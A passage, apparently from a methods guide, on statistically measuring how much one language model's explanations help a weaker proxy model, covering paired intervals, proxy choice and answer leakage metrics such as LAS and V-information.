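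Someone who knew only the two accuracies would have to treat them as results from two unrelated sets of questions. The standard error would then be √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.049, and the interval about 10 to 30 points. It is wider because it ignores the fact that the same questions tend to be hard in both conditions. It would also be exactly the same for very different sets of results:

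| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain | Unpaired interval | Paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 10 to 30 | 14 to 26 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 10 to 30 | 13 to 27 |
| 90 | 50 | 20 | 10 to 30 | 9 to 31 |

In the last row, the explanations turn 50 of the model's 90 correct answers into wrong ones. The two accuracies don't show this, which is the first reason to report the harmed cases. Zhang and Zhang found an extreme instance in which two prompts each scored 88 out of 120, although ten answers improved and ten got worse between them.

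The harmed cases also help predict how the explanations would affect a different reader. In the worked example, the explanations corrected 45 percent of the proxy model's wrong answers and turned 11 percent of its right answers wrong. A reader who started at 95 percent accuracy and responded at the same rates would gain about 2 points and lose about 11, so explanations that raised the proxy model's accuracy by 20 points would lower this reader's.

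The explanations may not have caused all ten harmed answers, since a model that answers with some randomness will change a few answers anyway. Running the no-explanation condition twice and counting the changes shows how many to expect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. If eight right answers turn wrong between two identical runs, ten is unremarkable. The split of 50 helped answers to 10 harmed is harder to attribute to chance. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be less than one in a million by McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed.

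The model may also have changed its answer on some of the 60 questions that stayed wrong. When there are more than two possible answers, Pal and colleagues separate the cases where the model repeated its wrong answer from those where it switched to a different wrong answer.

Recovered headroom makes it easier to compare tests with different starting points. Carton and colleagues corrected their scores in much the same way because their model labelled a comment as harmless even when it saw no words. An empty highlight therefore looked like a perfect justification for "harmless" until they subtracted the model's score on empty input. However, recovered headroom becomes erratic when there is little headroom. If the proxy model gets only 10 of 200 questions wrong, each question shifts the result by 10 percentage points. Even in the worked example, the 95 percent interval runs from about 25 to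 47 percent.

### When the simple interval is too narrow

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are related, as are different wordings of the same question. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The solution is to treat each group of related items as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this by resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings.

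Small tests need a different method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which standard 95 percent intervals for one model's accuracy on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. With 20 questions and no changed answers, the formula above would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that keeps the pairing.

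The explanation and its six alternatives make 21 possible pairs, and some may differ only by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models, and the same calculation works for comparing conditions. Choosing the one or two comparisons that matter before running anything is simpler still.

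The interval also depends on which questions the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 13-to-27-point interval is for the wider population. A tester interested only in these 200 questions needs to account for randomness in the replies, but not for the choice of questions.

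### Whether to drop explanations that reach a wrong answer

Suppose the explainer in the worked example answered 150 of the 200 questions correctly, and the results divide like this:

| Explainer's answer | Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 48 | 2 | +31 |
| Wrong | 50 | 2 | 8 | −12 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 10 | +20 |

Keeping only the first row raises the gain by half, to 31 points, without improving any of the explanations. This figure fairly measures how much the explanations help when the explainer is right, but not what a user would experience, because a user who could tell which answers were right would hardly need the explanations. Filtering also makes comparisons between explainers unfair, since each is scored on a different set of questions and a weak explainer may keep mostly easy ones. If the target is the explainer's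 own answer, there is no reason to filter.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 for explanations and kept only those that led to the right answer, allowing up to ten attempts per question. They then trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the results. On 11 of 18 tasks, it did worse than the same model trained on answers alone. Training on explanations differs from reading them in a prompt, but filtering by the answer did not prevent harm in this case. Repeated attempts also distort a test, because the explanations that are kept no longer represent what the explainer normally writes.

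### Scoring one explanation or one explainer

The gain of 20 points describes an explainer but doesn't show which of the 200 explanations were good. The individual scores of −1, 0 and 1 are a poor guide to that. For example, suppose an explanation raises the proxy model's chance of a right answer from 40 to 70 percent, which is a large improvement. With one reply in each condition, the score is 1 in 42 percent of tests, 0 in 46 percent and −1 in 12 percent. The test therefore shows no benefit 58 percent of the time, including the 12 percent in which the explanation appears to do harm.

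To score a single explanation, the tester needs many replies to the same question. Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, do this for instructions that a small model writes for a larger one. On reasoning tasks, they average ten of the larger model's answers with the instructions and subtract the average of ten without them. For the explanation above, ten replies per condition would leave a margin of error of about 42 points either way. That is tolerable in training, where errors average out over many questions, but too large for deciding which of two explanations is better. Distinguishing a 60 percent chance of a right answer from a 70 percent chance with the usual reliability takes about 350 replies per explanation.

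If the proxy model answers in one word and its developer exposes the probabilities, the tester can read the probability that the model gives to "yes" with and without the explanation. This removes the sampling noise. Miller recommends this method wherever the model doesn't need to reason before answering.

Turning down the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, is a worse idea. At temperature zero, a model always gives the answer it favours, even if it favours it by only 55 to 45. An explanation that raises the chance of a right answer from 45 to 55 percent would then score 1, while one that raises it from 55 to 95 percent would score 0. NAAIMES points out that some randomness remains even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests.

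For an explainer, extra replies help up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one reply to ten per question in each condition cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on real tests, randomness in the replies usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

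If more questions are available, adding them lowers the detectable difference more than collecting repeated replies does. Under Miller's assumptions, 1,980 questions with one reply each would lower it to 4.2 points with the same number of proxy runs, but would require ten times as many explanations.

Even a precise score for one explanation depends on how much the weaker model could improve on that question, so scores for single explanations are safe to compare only when the explanations answer the same question.

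## Choosing the weaker model

A gain measures how much a particular set of explanations helps a particular model. The two areas in the Kremlin explanation help a model that can compare numbers but didn't know the areas. They don't help a model that can't tell whether 68 or 85 is larger, and a model that already knew both areas probably had the right answer without them.

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, measured how much the choice of explainer and the choice of proxy model each matter. Four explainers each wrote one reasoning trace per question, and seven proxy models with 2 to 70 billion parameters read the same traces. For the questions that all four explainers had answered correctly, the researchers measured the share of each proxy model's own mistakes that the traces corrected. On school arithmetic, that share was 49 percent for one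 proxy model and 99 percent for two others. Across four sets of questions, the share differed by 34 to 50 percentage points between proxy models but only 6 to 10 between explainers.

The proxy models also barely agreed on which explainer helped most. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.13. This means two proxy models put the same two explainers in the same order about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since small errors can reorder explainers that are nearly equally helpful. When the researchers had the explainers plant an error in their own traces, the explainers differed by 38 to 62 points in how often they misled a reader, and tau rose to 0.60. Roytburg and colleagues compared twelve explainers and found that three small readers ranked them in much the same order. A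 single proxy model can probably distinguish a much better explainer from a much worse one, but not two that are nearly equally helpful.

Pal and colleagues' results on medical calculations show a reversal of this kind. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34 percent with QwQ-32B's traces and 26 percent with GPT-OSS-20B's. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37 percent with QwQ-32B's traces and 44 percent with GPT-OSS-20B's. With only 100 questions, either gap could be due to chance, but if a tester had used only one of these two models, the choice of model would have determined which traces scored higher.

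### Too weak and too strong

Suppose explainers A and B explain the same four-option questions to three proxy models. The figures are percentages of right answers.

| Proxy model | No explanation | With A's explanations | With B's explanations | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 27 | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Middling | 50 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Strong | 94 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

Every row uses the same explanations. The very weak model can't follow either set and scores close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, which is a floor effect. The strong model has only 6 points left to gain, which is a ceiling effect. A tester who used only the strong model would report that A and B explain equally well.

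A tester can detect a smaller lead by adding questions, but the number needed grows quickly. If A's and B's explanations lead to different results on 20 percent of the questions, they need about 150 questions to reliably detect a 10-point lead and nearly 16,000 to detect a 1-point lead.

Li and Goyal (2025) encountered both effects in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They gave open models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning on maths problems that the models had solved at most once in eight tries. They excluded five of their 15 models because those models did so well on the benchmarks that too few such problems remained. None of the other ten scored above 9.2 percent on the problems that all ten found hard. Programming problems suited the method better, with scores between 21 and 47 percent on the shared problems.

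The choice of weaker model also depends on how much the writer leaves unsaid. In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), strong readers given the most compressed traces recovered nearly all of the writer's accuracy, while weaker readers recovered less.

### Finding the usable range

A tester can find a suitable proxy model with a pilot run on perhaps 100 questions, kept apart from the ones used for scoring. Each candidate answers them first without explanations and then with explanations known to be good, such as checked, human-written ones that don't state the answer. Suppose the three models above score 31, 88 and 96 percent with the good explanations. The very weak model then gains 4 points over its baseline, the middling one 38 and the strong one 2, so only the middling model leaves much room for explainers' scores to differ.

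A low baseline alone doesn't show whether a model has a lot to gain from explanations or is too weak to use them. The very weak model's baseline is 27 percent, which leaves 73 points of headroom, the most of the three models, but good explanations barely raise its score.

A baseline below chance is a reason to read the model's replies. In the study by Aggarwal and colleagues, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 50 of 757 science questions right when it was shown no trace. Guessing would have gotten about 190 right, and a Gemma 2 model a sixth of its size got 524. The larger model presumably answered in a form the scoring program couldn't read. With traces, it corrected 95 percent of its mistakes, more than any other reader on those questions, quite possibly because the traces showed it how to format an answer. At the other extreme, Phi-4 got 735 right without traces, so its score for corrected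 mistakes depends on only 22 questions, each worth 4.5 points.

The pilot has to use the same kind of question as the real test. Cheng and colleagues list two small reader models, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B, that both score 63 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. But on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B scores 62 percent and SmolLM3-3B scores 10 percent.

Size is no safer as a guide, because small models keep improving. In the same list, Qwen3-4B solves 70 percent of the AIME problems and a later version of the same size solves 84 percent. A tester who switched to the newer model would lose nearly half the headroom, from 30 points to 16, and every explainer's gain would probably shrink even though the explanations hadn't changed. The tester can move to a smaller model or harder questions, but the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones. It helps to store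 the explanations and run both the old and new proxy models on them before retiring the old one. This is easier with open models, because anyone can keep a copy, while a provider can alter or withdraw a closed model.

### Proxy models related to the explainer

A weaker model from the explainer's own family may share its habits of phrasing and reasoning, and so benefit more from its explanations than a model from another family would. A proper test needs explainers from two families, each writing for weaker models from both.

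*CoT-X* (2025) tested eight models as both writers and readers, in all 64 pairings. The models were DeepSeek-R1 variants with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen3 variants with 1.7, 8, 14 and 32 billion. Each wrote reasoning for 7,501 five-option questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, and each answered the questions with reasoning from all eight. To shorten each trace to between 64 and 1,024 tokens, the researchers either kept only the opening or had Qwen3-32B select the important steps and rewrite them as a shorter argument. Same-family pairs did best, and the pattern held in Chinese and English translations of the questions. Across families, DeepSeek reasoning worked better for Qwen readers than Qwen reasoning did for DeepSeek readers.

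The paper presents these results as a colour map of accuracies and gives no average for each combination of families, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Accuracy also includes what the reader already knows. Qwen3-8B beats DeepSeek-R1-7B on these exams by more than 40 points when each uses its own reasoning, which might be enough to explain why Qwen readers did better with the other family's traces. Comparing each reader only with itself removes this problem:

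family advantage = ½ × [(DeepSeek readers with DeepSeek reasoning − DeepSeek readers with Qwen reasoning) + (Qwen readers with Qwen reasoning − Qwen readers with DeepSeek reasoning)]

Suppose DeepSeek readers score 40 percent with DeepSeek reasoning and 36 percent with Qwen reasoning, while Qwen readers score 84 percent with Qwen reasoning and 82 percent with DeepSeek reasoning. The two groups gain 4 and 2 points from reasoning by their own family, so the family advantage is the average, 3 points. The difference in overall accuracy between the two groups doesn't affect it.

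The two model families in *CoT-X* are also related, despite their different names. Li and Goyal list the R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters as Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of the full DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is therefore largely between different ways of training related models. Qwen3-32B also rewrote many of the traces, so DeepSeek readers often received DeepSeek reasoning that Qwen had reworded.

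Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, tested a more distant pair. They define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that a model continuing from it reaches the right answer:

potential of partial trace c = P(right answer | question, c) ≈ right answers in N continuations / N

They set N at 128. A model that is always right without help has a potential of 1 from the start, so its curve provides no information about the trace. This is the ceiling effect again. For the comparison across models, the small Qwen3-0.6B continued partial traces by Qwen3-32B and by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME problems. Even the first 20 percent of a trace raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy considerably, including on problems it had failed before. Traces from both models helped, but those from Qwen3-32B helped more.

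So the explanations also help an unrelated reader. The extra benefit from Qwen3-32B is harder to interpret, because the two writers differ in size and ability as well as family, and 20 percent of a longer trace is more text. To attribute the difference to family, the researchers would also have needed a small reader from the GPT-OSS family that did better with GPT-OSS traces.

Other results are mixed. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models took over each other's half-finished reasoning. Continuations within a family improved steadily as the reader received more of the reasoning, but those across families often went wrong. Li and Goyal, however, found that models did no better with reasoning from the teacher whose output they had been trained on. Their readers scored so low on these problems that a modest advantage would have been hard to detect.

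A same-family advantage is therefore likely, though its size is unknown, and it could decide a close comparison. If a tester uses a Qwen proxy model to compare a Qwen explainer with a Llama explainer, the Qwen explainer may win partly because it and the proxy are from the same family. Using a proxy model from a third family avoids this problem.

### Explanations fitted to one student

The usual test needs an explainer that is better at the task than the proxy model. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) compared how well a student model answered questions after reading a teacher model's explanations and after reading its own. On StrategyQA, Flan-T5-Large scored 58 percent with its own explanations and 63 percent with those of the larger Flan-T5-XL. When the roles were reversed, the larger model did worse the more of the smaller model's explanations it read.

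To fit explanations to the student, the researchers prompted the teacher with human explanations that had corrected that student, alongside the student's own failed attempts. An ordinary teacher saw randomly chosen human explanations instead. When the teacher explained a fifth of the questions, the fitted explanations raised the student's score by about 2 points more than the ordinary ones. With a stronger teacher, LLaMA-65B, and LLaMA-7B as the student, the improvement was 2.4 points (p = 0.09), which could plausibly be due to chance.

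Choosing which questions to explain made a bigger difference, up to 7 points when the teacher explained a fifth of them. A teacher that had the right answers and predicted where the student needed help brought the student's accuracy to 71 percent by explaining 40 percent of the questions. Explaining all of them brought it to only 63 percent, because some explanations replaced reasoning that had led to right answers.

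Later work focuses more on what the reader can carry out than on what it lacks. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that extra guidance can lower some models' accuracy, and suggests that the main question is whether the model receiving the guidance can execute it. Aggarwal and colleagues told the explainers nothing about the readers, so the explanations could not be fitted to them. A report of a gain should state what information the explainer had about the reader. If the explainer had information about its proxy model, the tester should repeat the test with a reader unknown to the explainer, since a fitted explanation may help only the first reader.

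### Training, context length and familiar questions

Two proxy models with the same baseline can still respond differently to an explanation if they were trained differently. A base model, trained only to continue text, may not answer yes or no when instructed to, so Saha and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, usually four to eight. An instruction-tuned model, which is further trained to follow prompts, usually answers in the right form but may also accept an explanation just because it is in the prompt. A model trained to reason at length tends to start its own solution, which makes the explanation's contribution harder to isolate. Roytburg and colleagues' two main proxy models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, were not explicitly trained to reason at length.

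Li and Goyal's controlled experiments show how much such choices matter. They trained copies of the same small Qwen2.5 models on correct solutions from three different teachers. The copies reached similar accuracy on a maths benchmark, but those taught by AM-Thinking-32B were worse at recovering after a passage of irrelevant reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved their recovery by 15 to 29 points, while their benchmark scores rose by only 5 to 8. A tester who replaces a proxy model with a newly trained version should therefore repeat the whole pilot, even if the baseline hasn't changed.

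Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, sets a simpler limit. *CoT-X* allowed 4,096 tokens in all. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote traces with a median length of around 3,000 tokens, some of them over 20,000, and the longer medical questions ran over 500 tokens. If the software cuts off whatever doesn't fit, the tester scores only the opening of the explanation. At 64 tokens, readers averaged 37 percent with the opening of a trace and 52 percent with a summary of the same length. The reader's reply needs space too. Bachmann and colleagues subtracted the length of the partial trace from a total of 32,000 tokens, so that a longer trace didn't also allow a longer solution.

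Public test questions cause a different problem, because a proxy model may have seen them in training. If it remembers the answer, it is right without the explanation and the question adds nothing to the gain. If it only partly remembers, a few words in the explanation may be enough to bring the answer back, which raises the gain even though the model had already seen the answer. It can be hard to tell from a reply whether the model remembered. Bachmann and colleagues show Qwen3-0.6B ending a long attempt at a competition problem with the right answer, 80, which nothing in its working supports. They call this a lucky guess, and the model's frequent failures from the same starting point support that reading, but a half-remembered answer could look similar.

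The best precaution against memorized answers is to use questions written after the proxy model's release. If there are too few of these, the tester can change the names and numbers in old questions, work out the new answers, and compare the model's baseline scores on the two versions. A model that scores 80 percent on the originals and 55 percent on equally hard variants probably remembers some of the originals.

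### A panel of proxy models

Checking whether a result is specific to one proxy model requires a panel of proxies. The panel should have three or more models, all within the usable range and from different families. This requires more proxy runs but no new explanations. The models should differ in ancestry and training as well as in name, since three sizes of Qwen3 are closer to one independent test than three.

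Suppose a panel scores A and B on 200 questions, again with different results on 20 percent of them.

| Proxy model | No explanation | Known good explanations | With A's | With B's | A's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 50 | 88 | 80 | 70 | 10 (4 to 16) |
| Family 2 | 46 | 85 | 74 | 67 | 7 (1 to 13) |
| Family 3 | 55 | 90 | 73 | 78 | −5 (−11 to 1) |

A's average lead is 4 points, which doesn't match the result for any of the three readers. The tester can say that A's explanations helped two of them more than B's did, and should look for what sets the third apart. That reader may be related to B, or may have trouble with the length of A's explanations. Averaging can also hide a real difference when some of the models are outside the usable range. Across the very weak, middling and strong models in the earlier example, A's 10-point lead with the middling model shrinks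 to an average of less than 4.

Agreement within a panel is weaker evidence than it may seem, because three independent proxy models would all favour the same explainer in one panel out of four even if A and B were equally good. Proxy models that share training data and answer the same questions would agree more often, so the difference between A and B needs a separate confidence interval for each proxy model. Holding one proxy model out while developing the explainer or its prompt is also useful, since repeated adjustments can fit the explanations to the panel, as Saha and colleagues' teacher fitted them to a student.

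A panel is unnecessary when the reader is known in advance. If a company plans to pass one model's explanations to a particular smaller model, that smaller model is the right proxy, even if it scores close to the floor or the ceiling. A gain near zero is then a valid result, because the explanations barely help the model the company plans to use.

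## Separating reasoning from a given-away answer

A panel of proxy models does not protect against answer leakage. If an explanation gives away the target answer, every model on the panel can copy it. Leakage can decide which method scores best. When Poché and colleagues hid the class names in their test, a baseline that only named the predicted class beat every explanation method they tried.

### Why good explanations leak

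If an explanation gives only the areas of the Kremlin and Disneyland, the proxy model still has to compare them. Adding "so the Kremlin would fit with 17 acres to spare" removes that step, even though the word "yes" never appears. Most people would consider the longer explanation better because it shows what the areas are meant to prove. Rejecting every explanation that implies its answer would therefore exclude most of the good ones.

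Hase and colleagues measured how often explanations give away the answer by having the T5 model predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this test, people's explanations gave it away about 85 percent of the time in CoS-E, a collection for multiple-choice commonsense questions, and about 97 percent of the time in e-SNLI. The e-SNLI task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One worker wrote "You can not infer they are at church", which shows that the answer is "neither" even to a reader who hasn't seen the two sentences.

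Both figures include lucky guesses. Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. If T5 guessed evenly among them whenever the explanation didn't reveal the answer, the real rates were nearer 78 and 96 percent. On yes-or-no questions, the same test would mark half of all leak-free explanations as leaking.

Whether leakage is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. *RealGuard* (2026) scores safety filters that explain their verdicts, and it gives a higher score when a model can recover the verdict from the explanation. That makes sense if a reviewer has to see which verdict the text supports. A second score, for whether the explanation fits the case and gives enough support, should keep a bare verdict from scoring well. Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking explanations as bad either, but they are concerned that a leaked answer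 makes it hard to tell how much the rest of the explanation contributed.

### Deleting the answer

The simplest remedy is to remove the answer from the explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which scores explanations of answers about images, masks every direct mention of the predicted answer before another model judges whether the explanation supports that answer. This works if the answer is a distinctive word and the explainer always uses it. Masking would miss a phrase like "17 acres to spare", which gives the answer away without stating it directly.

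How well searching a trace for the answer works depends on the answer's form. For AIME competition problems, whose answers are whole numbers, Cheng and colleagues searched the trace for the correct number standing alone. Even this can raise false alarms, since the same number may appear in an intermediate step. For multiple-choice exams and logic puzzles, they used a model as a judge, because a trace may express the answer as an option, a paraphrase or a filled-in grid.

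A judge catches some rewordings of the answer but needs a rule for what counts as a leak. *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, a 2026 paper on hints for maths problems, uses a narrow rule. Its judge flags a hint that states the answer or a mathematically equivalent value, so it catches 1/2 when a text search for 0.5 would miss it. It allows methods, reformulations and partial set-ups. A hint to divide 96 by 12 would presumably pass, although it leaves the reader only one step of arithmetic.

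The gap left by a deletion can itself be a clue. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, considered masking every leaking word before building a more elaborate metric. English usually puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, so the blank in "the Kremlin does ___ fit inside Disneyland" is almost certainly "not". In pilot experiments, their models learned to exploit such patterns.

Deletion can also remove too much. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had GPT-4.1-mini choose a move in chess endgames and explain it in three styles. Two other models then tried to identify the move. The figures below show the percentage they got right on 50 puzzles.

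| What the reader gets | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0 | 73.7 |
| Board and explanation with the moves masked | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Board and explanation with squares and move phrases masked too | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Board and another puzzle's explanation | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Masking the named moves removed nearly all the benefit, and what remained could be chance. Part of the drop came from replies without a readable move, which Parfenova counted as failures. Llama gave a readable move 88 percent of the time with the full explanation and 44 percent of the time with the masked one. Among readable replies alone, its success rate fell from 77 percent to 17 percent, compared with 9 percent when it saw only the board.

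Chess moves are also hard to explain without mentioning squares, so the heavier mask removes much of what a player would count as reasoning. Its score is therefore best read as a lower limit on what the explanations conveyed. The full-text score is an upper limit, and here the two are about 60 to 70 points apart.

A third reader, GPT-4.1-mini, recovered 38 to 40 percent of the moves from masked explanations in a larger run of about 190 puzzles per style, while Llama and Qwen stayed below 10 percent. But GPT-4.1-mini had originally chosen those moves and might well choose many of them again from the board alone. Only a run that gave the same model the board without an explanation could show how much the explanations added.

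For a reasoning trace, the tester can cut everything from the first appearance of the right answer onward instead of editing the text. When Roytburg and colleagues did this, they found that the leaked answers had raised the scores but had only moderately affected the ranking of their twelve explainers. The old and new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84.

Before concluding that an explanation gives away the answer, the tester should check whether the answer appears elsewhere in the prompt. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model the first tenth of explanations it had written with an answer key in view. The model got 99.7 percent of the arithmetic problems right with the key still in the prompt and 12.6 percent with the key removed. It got 11.3 percent right with the openings of explanations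 written without a key, so seeing the key had made the openings only slightly more revealing.

Those tutors had instructions to write as if they were deriving the answer. Seeing the answer can have a larger effect in other settings. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on reasoning written either with or without access to the answer. In two comparisons, models trained on reasoning written with access stated the right answer within the first fifth of their own reasoning 49 and 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 37 percent for models trained on reasoning written without it. Having the explainer write before it sees the right answer is therefore an easy precaution, though the explainer can still state whatever answer it reaches.

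### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues leave the explanations as they are and sort them instead. Their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability or LAS, starts from the idea that the proxy model can be right for three reasons: it could tell from the question, it learned something from the content of the explanation, or the explanation gave the answer away. Subtracting the accuracy without the explanation takes care of the question. To handle the leaked answer, they show the proxy model the explanation alone. If it picks the target answer, the item goes into the leaking group, and if not, into the non-leaking group. They then compute the gain in each group and average the two:

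LAS = ½ × (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

Both groups count equally, so the larger one can't dominate. The target is the explainer's answer, right or wrong.

Suppose 100 explanations give these results:

| Group | Questions | Right without the explanation | Right with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 50 | 78 | +35 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 8 | −10 |
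| All | 100 | 60 | 86 | +26 |

LAS = ½ × (35 − 10) = 12.5

The raw gain of 26 points falls by more than half only because LAS weights the groups differently. The leaking group contains 80 percent of the questions but gets 50 percent of the weight.

This reduces the influence of leaked answers without removing it. In the leaking group, the proxy model could answer from the explanation alone, so it is almost certain to be right when it also sees the question. The group's gain is therefore close to its headroom, which is 37.5 points in the example. Replacing all 80 explanations with "the answer is yes" or "the answer is no", as appropriate, would produce about the same 35 points.

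The non-leaking group includes explanations that withhold the answer, but also explanations that point to a wrong answer. One CoS-E question asks when people buy more products, and the options are "economic boom", "disagreements" and "being able to use". The answer was "economic boom", but the worker's whole explanation was "being able to use". Adding this explanation changed T5's answer from right to wrong. The explanation counts as non-leaking, even though it names an option, because that option is wrong. A negative gain in this group may therefore mean that some explanations were misleading, and is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning in the others.

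Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four systems built on T5. Two of the systems wrote explanations from the question alone, and the other two wrote them to support a particular answer. The margins are 95 percent intervals.

| Who or what explains | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 90.1 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
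| One model, explaining from the question alone | 93.7 | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 81.1 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| One model, explaining its answer | 99.97 | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 92.3 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Separate explainer, from the question alone | 93.9 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 82.2 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Separate explainer, one explanation per possible answer | 99.8 | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 88.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |

Accuracy here is how often the proxy model predicted the answer when given the question and the explanation. On SNLI, the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, one system reached 99.97 percent accuracy with a LAS of only 4.3. On the commonsense questions, the system with the highest accuracy, 92.3 percent, had a LAS slightly below zero. People's explanations led to a lower accuracy, 90.1 percent, but a much higher LAS, 14.7.

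The proxy model has to predict from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both together, so Hase and colleagues randomly left out the question or the explanation during training. Without that step, the proxy relied too much on explanations and did worse than an ordinary model when it saw only the question. That low baseline would have inflated every gain measured from adding an explanation.

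LAS weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, so it is unreliable when one group is very small. With 98 leaking items and 2 non-leaking ones, a single changed prediction in the smaller group moves LAS by 25 points. At a leakage rate of 97 percent, each non-leaking item counts 32 times as much as a leaking one. This sensitivity probably explains the wide margins of error for the two systems with almost perfect accuracy on SNLI. On a second set of SNLI pairs, the system that explained its own answer scored 2.7, plus or minus 8.6 points. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

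The margins don't cover differences between training runs. Hase and colleagues retrained everything twice with other random seeds, and the worst SNLI score, originally −15.8, was −5.6 in one rerun and −4.7 in the other, though the rank order mostly held. Replacing T5 with RoBERTa lowered the score for human explanations from 4.3 to −1.1. A tester who uses LAS should at least publish the size and gain of each group next to the average, because gains of 35 and −10 are more informative than their average of 12.5. Agreement with human readers was moderate, and attempts to train explainers for a higher LAS mostly produced small changes.

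### Information that a model can use

LAS counts only right and wrong answers. Several later metrics instead use the probability that the proxy model gives to the target answer. Suppose this probability is 0.5 without the explanation and 0.8 with it. The gain in information is

log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5 = log₂ 1.6 = 0.68 bits

One bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability. The measure reacts very strongly to confident mistakes:

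| Probability without the explanation | Probability with it | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | +2.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | −5.64 |

One explanation like the last cancels eight like the second.

In Claude Shannon's information theory, the information in a text doesn't depend on anyone's ability to read it. An explanation in Welsh contains as much information about the answer as its English translation, even though a model that never learned Welsh gets nothing from the Welsh version. Shannon's measure is therefore no use for scoring explanations. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed V-information, which counts only the information that a given class of models can extract. The V stands for the class, such as all the models one could get by training T5 Large.

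The definition has two parts. The V-entropy of an answer Y given some text C is the lowest average surprise that any model f in the class can achieve:

H(Y | C) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f(Y given C)

The information in an explanation R, for a reader that already has the text C, is the amount by which adding R lowers the surprise:

I(R → Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C and R)

The full name is conditional V-information because of this condition on C. Nobody can search through every model in a class, so researchers estimate it by training one model with the explanations and another without them, then taking the difference in log probability on test questions.

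If C is just the question, an explanation can still score well by leaking the answer. "The answer is yes" can raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, a gain of 0.99 bits, while the honest explanation above gained 0.68. *Chart-RVR* (2025) uses this difference to score reasoning about charts, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the reader. The formula doesn't correct for leakage, so a rationale that states the answer gets credit for the whole rise.

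Length could be another confounder. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.895 between the V-information of explanations and their average length across seven datasets. But five of the seven V-information values lie within 0.005 of zero, so the correlation depends largely on the other two datasets, film reviews (−0.222) and school arithmetic (0.178), which differ in many ways besides length.

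### REV: subtracting a restatement

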